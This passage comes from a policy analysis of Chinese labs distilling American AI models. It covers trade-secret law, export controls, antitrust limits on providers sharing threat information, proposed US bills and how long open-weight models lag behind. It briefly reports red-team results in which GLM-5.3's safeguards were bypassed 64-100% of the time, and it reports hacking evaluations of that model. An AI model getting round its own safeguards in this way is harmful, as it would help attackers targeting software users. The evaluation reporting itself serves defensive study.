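The restraint did not last. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was accusing China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he acknowledged that attacks had dropped at first. The next month the US indicted two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors accused them of breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems in order to reach those firms. Much of the hacking had apparently moved from the military to a more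 careful civilian agency and its contractors. The agreement provided no inspectors and set no penalty, and by then the two countries were in a trade war.

A similar promise on distillation would face another difficulty, because the 2015 text applied to governments, but companies carry out the distillation campaigns, and the US agencies say only that Beijing was "likely" aware. A promise not to "knowingly support" distillation would therefore not cover most of the alleged conduct. To cover it, each government would also have to promise to investigate its own companies when the other supplied specific evidence.

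The 2015 agreement is a partly encouraging precedent because it banned a narrow kind of conduct and private companies could measure at least some of the result. Providers can similarly count fraudulent accounts before and after an agreement. They would need an independent auditor, because a fall in the count could also mean the resellers had become better at hiding.

### What trade-secret duties under TRIPS add

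China and the United States are already bound by TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property. It requires every member to let companies protect secret information from rivals who obtain or use it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", and it defines a secret much as US law does. A footnote to Article 39 counts breach of contract as a dishonest practice, and also covers buyers who knew that the seller had obtained a secret dishonestly, or were grossly negligent in not knowing.

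These duties could help define the "IP theft" that Chinese officials said they were willing to act on. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify for protection than ordinary answers, as under US law.

However, TRIPS doesn't bind the labs directly. It requires China to provide laws and effective remedies, and China already has a law on trade secrets. To win a WTO case, the United States would have to show that this law or its enforcement falls short, and a few unsolved cases of distillation probably wouldn't be enough. China could also block a ruling by appealing it. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the US refused to approve new appointments.

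TRIPS also restricts what the US can demand. Members must generally treat foreigners at least as well as their own nationals when protecting intellectual property, but H.R. 8283 would protect only American-owned models. The US could defend the bill as a security measure, but American officials weaken that defence by regularly describing distillation as theft of intellectual property.

### China's draft export controls

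On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls that suggest Beijing is becoming more protective of its own AI technology. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 14 of them banned from export and 26 requiring a licence, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. It would require a licence to export a leading model's weights, source code, architecture or training methods. A model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

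- its training took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, particular skills, volume of use or a similar measure.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold. The largest training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceed the second threshold. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but exporters had to start registering planned exports of the listed technologies immediately.

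ChinaTalk interprets the controls on leading models mainly as protection for intellectual property. If that is right, China and the United States share an interest in stopping foreigners from taking valuable AI technology without permission. Their interests overlap only partly, because the draft covers technology that Chinese companies send abroad and does not appear to cover answers that foreign customers collect through an API. It also restricts companies that want to share their work, whereas American providers object to people taking their outputs without permission.

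The draft could bring the interests closer together if it changed how Chinese labs release their models. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, for example, would exceed the size threshold. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may be aimed partly at open releases, though the ministries have not settled what counts as exporting a model. If Z.AI couldn't publish the weights abroad and instead sold foreigners access through an API, it would face the same distillation problem as Anthropic and OpenAI.

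## What would coordinated action require?

Someone has to detect deceptive access before anyone can punish it, and a distiller who uses several providers leaves each with only part of the evidence. Suppose a distiller sends 1,000,000 requests a day, divided equally among five providers, with 20,000 accounts at each. Each account then sends

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{5 \times 20{,}000} = 10$$

requests a day, which looks like ordinary use. These numbers are realistic. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day with Claude alone, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts. After 30 days the distiller has 30 million exchanges, but no provider has seen more than 6 million of them, or 300 from any account.

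Suppose the distiller has 20,000 false identities and uses each one to open an account at every provider. Each provider exposes 10% of them a month, so on its own it can close 2,000 accounts. If the providers share what they find, an identity survives only when all five miss it. The share they expose is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

so each provider can close about 8,200 accounts. The gain would be smaller if the five used similar detectors and missed the same identities. The distiller could also use different identities at each provider, but it would then need 100,000 of them.

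Sharing flags also spreads mistakes. If 1,000,000 honest customers use the same five providers, and each provider independently flags 0.1% of them by mistake, each wrongly flags about 1,000 people. If every provider automatically banned anyone whom another had flagged, nearly 5,000 honest customers would lose access to all five. A provider should therefore treat another's flag as a reason to investigate.

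Coordination can lose much of its effect if one provider stays out. If the other four blocked the distiller completely, it could still send all 1,000,000 requests to the fifth, at 50 per account.

### What providers already share

By early April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

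CNAS has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two providers can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt. But changing one word changes the hash, so this works only when a distiller reuses a prompt exactly.

It is unclear how much information the companies share in practice. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. But Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs. Both could be true if the companies pass on individual warnings but don't plan a joint response.

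OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. He was talking about safety in general, but his remark suggests that antitrust law is not the only obstacle to coordination. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

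### When sharing becomes a boycott

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The risk to providers depends on what they agree to do.

- One provider warns another that a payment card has funded false accounts, and the second investigates and decides for itself what to do. A court would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Just Security expects narrow sharing of this kind to survive such a review.
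- Five providers agree to refuse a named customer. This looks like a group boycott, which is much riskier, especially if the customer cannot compete without access to their models.
- The providers agree to sell new models only to trusted customers for the first few months. This could delay distillation, and it would have to be a joint decision because a distiller may need only one of several comparable models. But Just Security warns that courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal whatever its benefits.

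Company lawyers have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They took comments on a replacement until May 2026 but had not issued it by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, an AI Central newsletter article. The two agencies can review a specific plan in advance, but this often takes months.

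### Does the 2015 cybersecurity law help?

Companies once had similar doubts about sharing information on hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of such information. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust and other claims when they share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* explains that companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

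The Act expires on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

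Renewing the Act would not solve the problem for AI providers. Just Security argues that the Act does not cover distillation, which is probably true of most requests but not all. The Act covers unauthorised efforts to harm the security or confidentiality of a computer system or the information on it. Using stolen API keys probably qualifies, and attempting to extract encrypted reasoning may. It is much harder to argue that the Act covers a customer who gives a false name and buys ordinary answers. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and it does not let competitors organise boycotts or exchange customer lists.

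Companies that share information without the Act's protection may also face claims under federal wiretap law and state privacy laws, according to Mondaq. Prompts are especially sensitive because they can contain medical details, passwords or a company's unpublished code. Providers could reduce the risk by sharing payment and network indicators first, and the text of a prompt only if those are inconclusive. Under European data-protection law, fraud prevention can justify sharing personal data, but companies may share only what they need for that purpose.

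### A proposed antitrust exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, including distillation. They could also agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI, if they told the Justice Department in advance.

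The bill would help with distillation less than its sponsors suggest. It covers distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs. Even if Beijing knew of the campaigns, that would not make a private company such as Moonshot state-controlled. Another clause covers unauthorised access by anyone, including systematic querying to distil a model, but only if it creates a substantial risk of a serious harm listed in the bill, such as help with weapons. A private lab that copies ordinary programming skills might therefore fall outside the exemption.

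Companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. A provider that stops a distiller also protects its own sales, and an opposing lawyer would surely point this out.

The bill is unclear about whether companies may jointly refuse to supply a customer. The part on sharing information does not permit boycotts, but the part on limiting the "use" of AI has no such restriction. A court would have to decide whether refusing to supply a particular reseller counts as a limit on use.

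Much of the opposition concerns a different kind of cooperation. AI companies have asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

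These objections are much weaker against warnings about stolen cards. But the Schiff–Banks bill protects both such warnings and agreements to delay models, so opposition to the agreements could also block protection for the warnings. Congress could avoid this by passing the information-sharing provision on its own.

The bill does not appear to have become law. In September Bloomberg reported that it had been added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, which suggests that it may not have stayed in.

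### Clouds and aggregators

Cloud platforms sell access to several companies' models, and aggregators let software reach many models through one account. In the example, an aggregator might see one customer's requests to all five providers, which no single provider could see.

These intermediaries would have to verify their customers and give the provider a consistent label for each one, so it could recognise repeated abuse without learning the customer's name. They would also have to stop banned customers from returning and forbid the sale of recorded conversations.

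Wildeford and Bearman recommend light identity checks, particularly for customers who buy access in large volumes. But each account in the example sends ten requests a day, so none would reach a high-volume threshold. Checking every customer would catch more false accounts but burden everyone. A better rule would require checks when several accounts appear to be connected, whatever their individual volume.

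Cloud companies may resist, and Just Security reports that industry groups have already complained about the compliance burden that H.R. 8283 could place on them. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also have conflicting interests because they develop their own models and, as AI Central notes, each has a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. A provider that tells one of them about suspicious customers may be giving commercial information to a rival or an investor in a rival.

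Some aggregators might welcome a common rule because it would stop competitors from attracting customers with weaker checks. Proxy resellers would not, because they earn more as their traffic grows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) therefore wants the government to consider using a 2022 law on trade-secret theft to sanction those who give distillers significant support.

### Following the money

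A proxy reseller has to collect money from its customers and pay the provider. American payment firms can do little to block the customers' payments. Chinese vendors openly resell accounts on Taobao, an online marketplace, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions, according to a House Select Committee report quoted by ASIS International. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies accused of distillation.

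Payment firms have more influence over how the reseller pays the provider. If one card funds ten accounts at each of five providers, the card network can see payments for all 50, while each provider sees only its own ten. Card companies may also learn that a card is stolen before the provider does. They could warn the providers or decline the payments without seeing any prompts.

Resellers could respond by using more cards, which would raise their costs but also make the accounts harder to link to one another. Payment firms would have to investigate alerts and would sometimes decline an honest customer's payment. They have little reason to do this for AI providers in particular unless stolen cards are already costing them money.

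### What governments could supply

Governments can obtain evidence that companies cannot, such as who owns a shell company or who bought a set of transcripts. Commentators at Lawfare were "underwhelmed" by the help the White House promised in its April memo. The September advisory describes the distillers' methods, but providers also need identifiers they can match against their own accounts. Intelligence agencies may be unwilling to release these if that would expose a source.

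Lawmakers have also proposed a permanent channel. The Straits Times reports that a draft of H.R. 8283 and a House Select Committee report both encouraged a government-backed information-sharing centre. The bill as introduced would create a voluntary, confidential way for providers to report attacks to the government. IAPS points out that the bill does not expressly let the department receiving the reports pass them to other agencies, which may need them to decide on sanctions. IAPS also wants the government to study the antitrust and privacy barriers before proposing a remedy. This would help keep any exemption narrow, but the companies' lawyers would have to wait for the result.

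IAPS proposes a defence framework led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. The framework would set minimum standards for controlling access and for detecting, preventing and responding to distillation. It would mainly help small providers, clouds and aggregators that lack the expertise to design their own defences.

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, adopted part of this idea in the AI Cyber Defense Act, which they introduced on 22 October 2026. Under the bill, NIST would work with industry to define "distillation attack" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The House sent the bill to its science committee soon after it was introduced, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it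 before then.

The definition could matter more than the standards. If NIST limited it to deceptive access, instead of including every breach of a provider's terms as H.R. 8283 does, companies would have a clearer rule about what to report. The AI Cyber Defense Act defines the private-sector participants as businesses, including those that develop or sell AI or supply computing power, so NIST should also consult academic researchers and safety testers, whose work a broad definition could restrict.

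The bill's timetable is loose. NIST would have 180 days to begin working with industry. It would have no separate deadline for finishing the standards, and then a further year to publish them. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and NIST used all the time allowed, the standards would not appear until mid-2028 at the earliest, even if industry agreed on them at the first meeting. NIST could publish sooner, and it already writes voluntary guidance on AI without such a law.

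### Why a provider might hold back

Customers dislike identity checks, so a provider that introduces them may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two providers offer similar models. Checks cost each provider $0.5 million a year. If only one provider introduces them, $3 million of business moves to the other. A distiller needs access to only one provider, and its new model would then cost each provider $5 million in lost sales. The table shows one provider's yearly result, in millions of dollars.

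| | The other provider checks identities | The other provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| This provider checks identities | −0.5 | −8.5 |
| This provider does not | −2 | −5 |

Each provider does best by doing what the other does. If both start without checks, neither wants to introduce them first, but if each trusts the other to introduce them, both will. A public commitment that outsiders could verify might be enough to create that trust.

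In this example, the result changes if the new model costs each provider less than $3.5 million. If it cost them $2 million, a provider that skipped the checks while its rival introduced them would gain $1 million. Each would then prefer to leave the checks to the other, and an agreement would need some form of enforcement. Without a reliable measure of the damage from distillation, providers cannot know which situation they are in.

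Providers could make such an agreement among themselves, but competitors who jointly decide how to treat customers raise antitrust questions. A public standard would reduce this problem because each provider could adopt it independently. Cloud platforms and large customers could also require it in their contracts, so a provider without checks would lose business too.

### Keeping honest rivals in the market

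Shared defences can also exclude legitimate competitors. A start-up that builds a product on Claude may breach Anthropic's ban on competing products without using a stolen card or a false name. If Anthropic reported the start-up as a distiller and four other providers acted on the report, it could lose access to every leading closed model at once, perhaps without knowing why.

Providers could prevent much of this harm by sharing only evidence of deceptive access, not information about what a customer is building. Each provider should decide for itself whether to ban a customer, tell the customer about any ban and offer an appeal. An independent body could hold the shared records, delete old ones and check whether companies had used them against rivals.

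Small providers outside the Frontier Model Forum get none of its warnings, yet distillers may turn to them when larger providers improve their defences. The Forum could share indicators with non-members that accept the same privacy rules as members.

### Costs and possible vetoes

| Step | Main cost | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Providers share indicators | Legal review and more mistaken flags | Company lawyers, or a large provider that stays out |
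| Clouds and aggregators verify customers | Identity checks and lost customers | The companies themselves and their lobbyists |
| Payment firms act against resellers | Investigations and wrongly declined payments | Banks and card companies |
| US agencies issue antitrust guidance | Some risk that companies use it as cover for collusion | The Justice Department or the FTC |
| Congress protects sharing by law | Fewer legal remedies for people whom sharing harms | Either chamber, or the president |
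| The government shares intelligence | Exposure of sources | The agencies that hold it |
| NIST writes voluntary standards | Staff time, and compliance costs for small companies | Industry, by not adopting them |

Antitrust guidance is probably the easiest place to start, because it needs no vote in Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC could repeat their 2014 approach and state that companies may warn one another about stolen credentials, false identities and the networks behind them. The statement would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Companies still wanted a law after 2014 for that reason, and Congress took another 20 months to pass one.

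## How long is the window?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the "window to act is narrow", but it did not say how long the window was or what would close it. More than nine months later, Congress has passed no law on distillation and providers are still improving their defences. Whether they are too late depends on what they want to prevent, because "the window" can mean three different periods:

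- the time before a distiller has copied a particular skill from a new model;
- the time before someone publishes a model with that skill as open weights, which nobody can recall;
- the time before distillers can keep improving their models without a teacher.

### How far behind other models are

A distiller has copied a skill when its student model can do what the teacher does. Outsiders can't see when that happens inside a lab, so they compare release dates. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, it is four months behind.

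Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons based on indexes that combine many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. CAISI, part of NIST, has tested both overall performance and hacking skills. Two of the CAISI results below come from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

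| Tester | Model | Skills tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open-weight models | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
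| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the window depend heavily on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The trend is also inconsistent. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up there, but the gap Epoch AI measured in general skills grew slightly.

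The four-month figure may also understate how much the models differ. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

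None of these figures measures how long copying takes. The lag includes a lab's own research and any wait before release, and a lab can catch up without copying. If a lab did copy a skill, the copying took no longer than the lag and perhaps much less time, since the largest distillers can collect enough examples for a round of fine-tuning within days.

### The claims about GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself, and compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced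 in April and offered only to trusted defenders.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six attempts could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but these techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

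NIST agreed that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. That estimate is compatible with Anthropic's comparison, because Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag is harder to reconcile with the comparison, because it would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two models may therefore be equal on ExploitBench without being equal at hacking in general.

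GLM-5.3 also trails Mythos 5, the newer version that Anthropic released in June, on Z.AI's own figures. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's success rates, probably because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

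The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded in November that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. NIST's estimate supports that conclusion, but Epoch AI's does not.

It is also unclear how much distillation contributed. Z.AI probably couldn't have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, because Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Z.AI must have developed the skill itself or learned part of it from other models. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.AI attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says that hacking ability grew faster than expected.

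Distilled data helps most in post-training, and the 17 days of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.AI fell in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2, had already suggested that Z.AI distilled that model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The timing is consistent with distillation, but nobody has shown that distillation produced the hacking skills. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to extract such skills from Claude Fable and gave up.

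### After a lab publishes the weights

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. AISI explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Z.AI can give its next model better safeguards, but it can't add them to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

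Outsiders have very little time to react once a lab announces such a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. K3 performed well below the best American models, although in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a poorly defended company network. If the testers had found something much worse, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot or the Chinese government to stop the release.

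Defences against distillation have to work while the lab is still collecting data. Once the lab has trained the model, better account checks can't stop it from publishing the weights.

Defenders can still use the time before an open-weight model catches up. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with Mythos Preview. But the repairs protect users only once they receive them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Software companies can protect their users from open-weight models, distilled or not, by shortening this delay.

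Cloud companies can refuse to run a dangerous model, but this helps only while the model needs their hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. Misuse of open-weight models may already have begun. The House committees cite break-ins at several South Korean banks in late September and early October, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

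### When distillers no longer need a teacher

A lab no longer needs a teacher model when it can write its own training tasks, grade its student model's attempts reliably and pay for the computing power that reinforcement learning requires. If Reuters' sources are right that better safeguards slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, some labs still need a teacher. But they may not need one for much longer, because most of the computation in post-training already goes into the student's own attempts, and Chinese suppliers could learn to produce the training tasks they lack.

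Smaller labs can also distil open-weight models instead. A lab that lost access to Claude could train on answers from GLM-5.3, which is perhaps four to seven months behind. Thinking Machines did something similar with Kimi K2.5. American providers may therefore already be unable to stop smaller labs from distilling a fairly strong model. Z.AI has more to lose from being cut off, because GLM-5.3 leads other open-weight models in some skills and Z.AI has no stronger open-weight teacher for them.

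Computing power may determine when the leading Chinese labs become independent. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. He said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on Chinese alternatives. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

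Next year's releases will offer a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. If American safeguards hold and Chinese models still keep pace, their developers probably didn't depend on it much. If Chinese models fall further behind, the cause will be hard to identify, because Anthropic announced its new safeguards only five weeks before the rule on overseas computing took effect. Researchers could compare labs that rent chips abroad with labs that rely more on Chinese hardware. If both groups slow down equally, the computing rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

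### One deadline or many?

Each new model gives a provider another chance to prevent copying, even if distillers have already copied its older models. The provider can protect the new model if defences are ready on release day.

By contrast, once a strong hacking model is openly released, attackers have that level of skill for good, and protecting the next Claude from distillation can only delay their reaching the level above it. The closest thing to a single deadline is the point at which Chinese labs no longer need American models to train their own. Even then, the window could reopen if an American lab invented a new way of training models, because Chinese labs would again have something to gain from its models' outputs.

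Anthropic's claim is therefore right about each model but misleading as a deadline for policy. Better safeguards reportedly slowed two Chinese labs in the autumn, which could not have happened if the last chance to act had passed in the spring.

AI developers release new models much faster than governments make laws. Anthropic announced or released a leading model every two to three months: Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June. The table compares this pace with other relevant periods and dates.

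| Clock | Length or date | What it means for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's switch to a new teacher | 24 hours | Defences must be ready when a model comes out |
| From announcement to open weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 11 days to two weeks | Outsiders have little time to test the model |
| Anthropic's leading models | Two to three months | Distillers get a new teacher |
| Lag of open-weight models | Roughly four to eight months | Defenders can prepare |
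| Moonshot's major releases | About six months | A delay of several weeks can make skills miss a release |
| Assessment under H.R. 8283 | 180 days after enactment | Anthropic would release two or three leading models in that time |
| Start of NIST's work under the AI Cyber Defense Act | Up to 180 days after enactment | The standards themselves could take another year or more |
| New Congress | 3 January 2027 | Bills that have not passed lapse |
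| Licence deadline for overseas computing | 17 February 2027 | Some Chinese labs could lose rented chips, but distillation remains possible |

By the time an open-weight model catches up with one Claude model, Anthropic has usually released at least one more. A law that names particular models or campaigns will soon be out of date, but one that deals with stolen cards and false identities can apply to every new model.

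### The defence bill and the next Congress

The annual defence bill is the last major opportunity to pass a distillation measure before the current Congress ends. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department but does not mention distillation.

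The later negotiations concentrated on chips. On 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, while the House version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lau and colleagues name four bills whose provisions lawmakers wanted to attach, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment.

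As of early December, the bill therefore appears to contain nothing on distillation, unless the antitrust exemption for security cooperation has survived.

Supporters of H.R. 8283 will then have to start again. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and nearly all of the bill's cosponsors are Republicans. Other AI bills have stalled too. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

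The new majority also has to decide who will write AI legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee, and Senator Chris Van Hollen a House-Senate panel. Some incoming committee leaders fear that another panel would complicate work they have already begun.

If a new version of H.R. 8283 became law on 1 July 2027, the assessment would be due on 28 December. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have released four to six more leading models by then, so the government would be reporting on campaigns against models that distillers had probably stopped using.

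### Acting now or measuring first

The House committees cite Huawei to argue for speed. Congress heard a warning about the Chinese company's network equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because developers can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. This is a good reason to find out soon which models run in American infrastructure, but a weaker reason to hurry a law on distillation, because a Chinese model built without distillation would spread in the same way.

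In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls on Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and on the government to put the distillers on the Entity List. She argues that this would give American developers more time to make their models safe. The penalties would have to slow the distillers down, but Z.AI kept distilling after it was listed. American developers would also have to spend the extra time on safety.

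Representative Sam Liccardo, arguing for AI safety rules in general, says Congress is waiting for documented harm, as it did with social media. This is a serious objection to delay for open-weight models, because the first documented harm may come from a model that nobody can withdraw.

Sokhansanj argues for restraint until CAISI has studied how much distillation adds to dangerous skills. He mainly worries that Congress or the courts will give providers new rights over their models' outputs, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Such rights would be hard to withdraw if the study found little harm, because companies would have built their businesses around them. GLM-5.3 gives his argument some support. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but this open-weight model still matched it on one important test four months later, and a law against distillation might not have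 prevented that.

A six-month study would leave two or three more of Anthropic's leading models without the protection of a new law. That loss is real but limited, because a later law could still protect the models after them. The harm would be much greater if one of the unprotected models had a dangerous new skill that distillers could copy and publish. A provider can reduce that risk without waiting for Congress by restricting access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

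Some of the measuring can be quick. Z.AI released GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later. Finding out what distillation contributed would take longer, because researchers would have to train models for comparison. The agencies could start now on the assessment that H.R. 8283 would require, and Congress could make sanctions depend on what they find.

Providers can block stolen cards, warn one another about false accounts and protect hidden reasoning before the results are in, and they can undo these measures if the drawbacks prove too great. A legal definition that treats every breach of a provider's terms as an attack is much harder to undo. Congress should wait for the evidence before adopting one, or at least give it an expiry date.
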